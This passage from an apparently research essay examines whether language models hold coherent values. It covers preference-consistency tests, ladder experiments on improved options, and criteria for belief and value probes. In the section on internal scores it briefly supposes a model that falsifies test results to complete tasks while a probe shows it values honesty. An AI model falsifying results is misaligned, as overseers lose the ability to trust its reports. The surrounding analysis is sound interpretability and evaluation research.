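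Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, because related questions don't always call for the same answer. As Moore and colleagues point out, a person can think euthanasia immoral without wanting to ban it. The comparison also favours the models, because each person gave one definite answer per question, whereas the researchers used the probabilities that models assigned to the answers. A nearly undecided person who switches from yes to no gets the maximum inconsistency score of 0.46, but by the same formula a model that moves from 60/40 to 40/60 gets about 0.07. The text-completion model may look especially consistent because it gives both answers similar probabilities on many questions, which would make it partly resemble the scorer that never changes. Shen and colleagues found such near-even probabilities in other text-completion models.

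Moore and colleagues also found that consistent answers may not depend on the right value. They added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Names of unrelated values often changed the answers more than the name of the value the item was meant to measure.

Decades of research on human decisions further weaken the case for requiring strict consistency. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic collect evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question instead of recalling ones they already have. People give systematically different answers when they choose between two options than when they put a price on each, though both methods should reveal the same preference. For example, someone might choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the chance of the large prize.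 In an article also titled *The construction of preference*, Slovic asks how preferences can even be defined if different methods rank the options differently.

Some people conclude that humans have fewer settled preferences than they think, and others that a preference can be genuine without surviving every change of method. Both conclusions allow a weaker requirement, which is that content should matter more than format in at least some comparisons involving the value in question. People easily meet this requirement when choosing between a child's life and a pet parrot, and the rankings found by Mazeika and colleagues suggest that large models do too. People and models may both fail to meet it when the options are close.

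### Making an option better

Coherent preferences should also respond sensibly when the options change. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after A improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They varied how strongly a statement expressed one property, for example by making a recession milder or deeper. They did not vary numbers of items, and they excluded properties that could change only in quantity.

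Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each original statement, making a ladder of seven. The researchers revised some of the ladders, and kept the 100 out of 146 on which another model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the intended order. Each version then competed with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times against each, with the order of the options reversed in half the trials. If p₁ is the share of trials won by the worst version against one outside statement and p₇ the share won by the best, a coherent model should satisfy

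$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

Across 16 models and settings, an average of 59.5% of these sequences never decreased. The figure ranged from 10.1% for a text-completion version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When two versions of the same statement competed directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A version's place on the ladder also helped predict choices the researchers had held back from the fitting.

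Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to improvements without having a fully coherent ordering. This is a real challenge to the view that a well-fitting utility function demonstrates coherent values. They also argue that the reversals are not just noise, because models' choice rates were usually near 0 or 1. That argument is weaker, because the researchers set the temperature to 0. A model that leans 51/49 towards an option would then choose it almost every time, and a slight change of wording could make it choose the other option almost every time. They add that the failures were concentrated in contested areas such as religion and personal freedom, but those two categories contained only four ladders.

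The test can also be too lenient. A sequence passes if all seven choice rates are equal, so a model that ignored every improvement would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, but its choices rose significantly with the quality of the version in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of all. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3% of the time, yet showed a significant trend in 86.1% of comparisons. Opus may have had such strong preferences that a better version rarely changed its choice, which would be coherent, but the pass rate alone can't distinguish this from ignoring the improvements.

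Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, by 17 to 33 percentage points. But it lowered the rate for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%, so reasoning does not reliably make choices more coherent.

### Can the criteria for beliefs be used for values?

Philosophers have worked out more explicit standards for beliefs than for values. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model functions as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

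The accuracy criterion requires the representation to match the truth on questions where the model should know the answer. Values have no such truth to check against. A researcher could use the model's own choices instead, as Gilg and colleagues did, but those choices may themselves be unstable. A better starting point would be choices that stay the same in every format. For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein similarly recommend starting with obvious, settled facts.

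Several explanations fit easy cases equally well. On settled facts, "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists". On easy value questions, what the model favours often coincides with what most people favour or what a polite assistant would say. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes whose accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% after researchers added negated sentences. A value probe needs similarly difficult cases, such as the evil persona that Gilg and colleagues used, which separates what the model currently favours from what is harmless.

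Coherence requires the representation to give the same answer to sentences with the same meaning and opposite answers to a sentence and its negation. Much of this applies to values. A model that favours lowering the voting age should not also favour keeping it where it is. But Herrmann and Levinstein also expect beliefs to combine according to the rules of logic and probability, and preferences need not combine this way. Anyone who is sure of two facts should be sure of both together, but someone who would welcome either a tax cut or a new hospital may oppose doing both because of the cost.

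Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. Truth is one property, so it is reasonable to expect one direction to represent it in both geography and arithmetic, but values may be plural. If a model represented honesty and security in unrelated ways, with no common scale, a single preference vector would fail the test even though the model had both values. Good transfer across topics is therefore evidence for a general preference, but poor transfer is at most weak evidence against particular values.

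The last criterion, use, requires the representation to guide what the model does. It applies most directly to values, since a preference that never influenced any choice would hardly be a preference. Steering is evidence that a direction can influence choices. But Gemma made nearly all the same choices after Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, so the evidence that the model relies on that vector is weak.

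No single criterion is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many things other than belief can be coherent, including "most Westerners believe this". Similarly, a probe for what most people approve of could be coherent across every paraphrase without measuring what the model favours.

### Noise, no value, or a preference that depends on context

An unstable answer could mean that format adds noise to an underlying value, that there is no value to find, or that the model's preference depends on its situation. A simple equation helps to separate these readings. Let y be the model's answer about item i in context c and format f:

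$$y_{icf} = \mu_i + \kappa_{ic} + \varphi_{icf}$$

Here μ is the model's general attitude to the item, κ is the change due to the context, and φ is the combined effect of format and random sampling. If the noise reading is right, μ differs clearly between items and φ averages out. If the model has no such value, only φ matters. If the preference depends on context, κ is large.

| Reading | Observation that would favour it |
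|---|---|
| Noise around a value | Averages over two unrelated sets of formats give the same ranking, which also predicts choices in other settings. |
| No value | The two averages give unrelated rankings, or the answers don't reverse when the content does. |
| A preference that depends on context | Formats agree within each context, and the ranking changes between contexts in the same way every time. |

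The findings support different interpretations. The broad priorities in *Utility Engineering* look like values with some noise. When Liu and colleagues reversed the options, their trained models mostly appeared to change sides, so the models seem to have learned an answer number more than an opinion. Trhlik and colleagues found larger changes between writing tasks than between paraphrases, which suggests dependence on context. Human preferences can depend on context too. Simon and colleagues (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain their later decisions.

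Instability on a single question may also mean that the model is indifferent between the options, which differs from having no settled ranking of them. Researchers can distinguish the two by making one option slightly but clearly better. Suppose a model's choice between two policies changes with their order. If the model values the policies equally, it should prefer the improved one once the researcher has corrected for position bias. If the corrected preference still switches between the policies from one wording to the next, the model probably has no settled ranking.

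Ajayi and colleagues' ladders could support such a test. A researcher would find a statement from outside a ladder that roughly ties with the ladder's middle version, then check whether the next version up beats that statement in both orders and in several paraphrases. The improvement between the two versions has to be noticeable, because a model's failure to respond to a trivial one would prove little.

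### Is a stable internal score the model's real value?

If a probe's score stayed the same while the model's answers changed, the score might measure the model's real value and the answers might be distorted reports of it. Whether this is the right interpretation depends partly on what a value is. On a dispositional view, a model has a value if it is disposed to act in certain ways. On a representational view, it has a value if it has an internal state that plays the right role in producing action.

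Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief need no access to internal states. Decision theorists, for example, infer what people believe and want from their choices. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models mainly for practical reasons, because the models' behaviour gave little evidence while their activations were fully accessible. Models that carry out long tasks now provide much more behaviour to study, so the case for relying on activations is weaker than it was in 2024.

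The two views differ only when a stable score fails to predict behaviour. Suppose a probe indicates that a model strongly favours honesty under every wording, but the model regularly falsifies test results when that would complete a task. On the dispositional view, the model doesn't value honesty much, whatever the probe detects. On the representational view, it may value honesty and fail to act on it, as people sometimes do.

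The second interpretation needs independent support, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any probe's failure. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use provides a test. If strengthening the internal state makes the model falsify less often, and removing it makes the model falsify more, the state is at least competing with other influences. If neither change has any effect, the score probably only reflects which tasks involve honesty, and it would not count as a value under either view.

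Stability can limit how well a score predicts behaviour. Suppose half the variance in a model's actions comes from differences between items that hold across contexts, and half from how the model treats particular items differently in each context. A score that never changes with context can explain at most the first half, so its correlation with the actions cannot exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. A score that changes with context could predict the actions better, although it would look less stable.

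The model's answers can't be assumed to reflect its real values either. Shen and colleagues averaged survey answers over many formats, but the averages still poorly predicted the models' ratings of related actions, and those ratings were themselves statements rather than conduct. A fair comparison would test how well the probe's scores and the averaged answers each predict what the model does in new tasks, especially where the two measures disagree.
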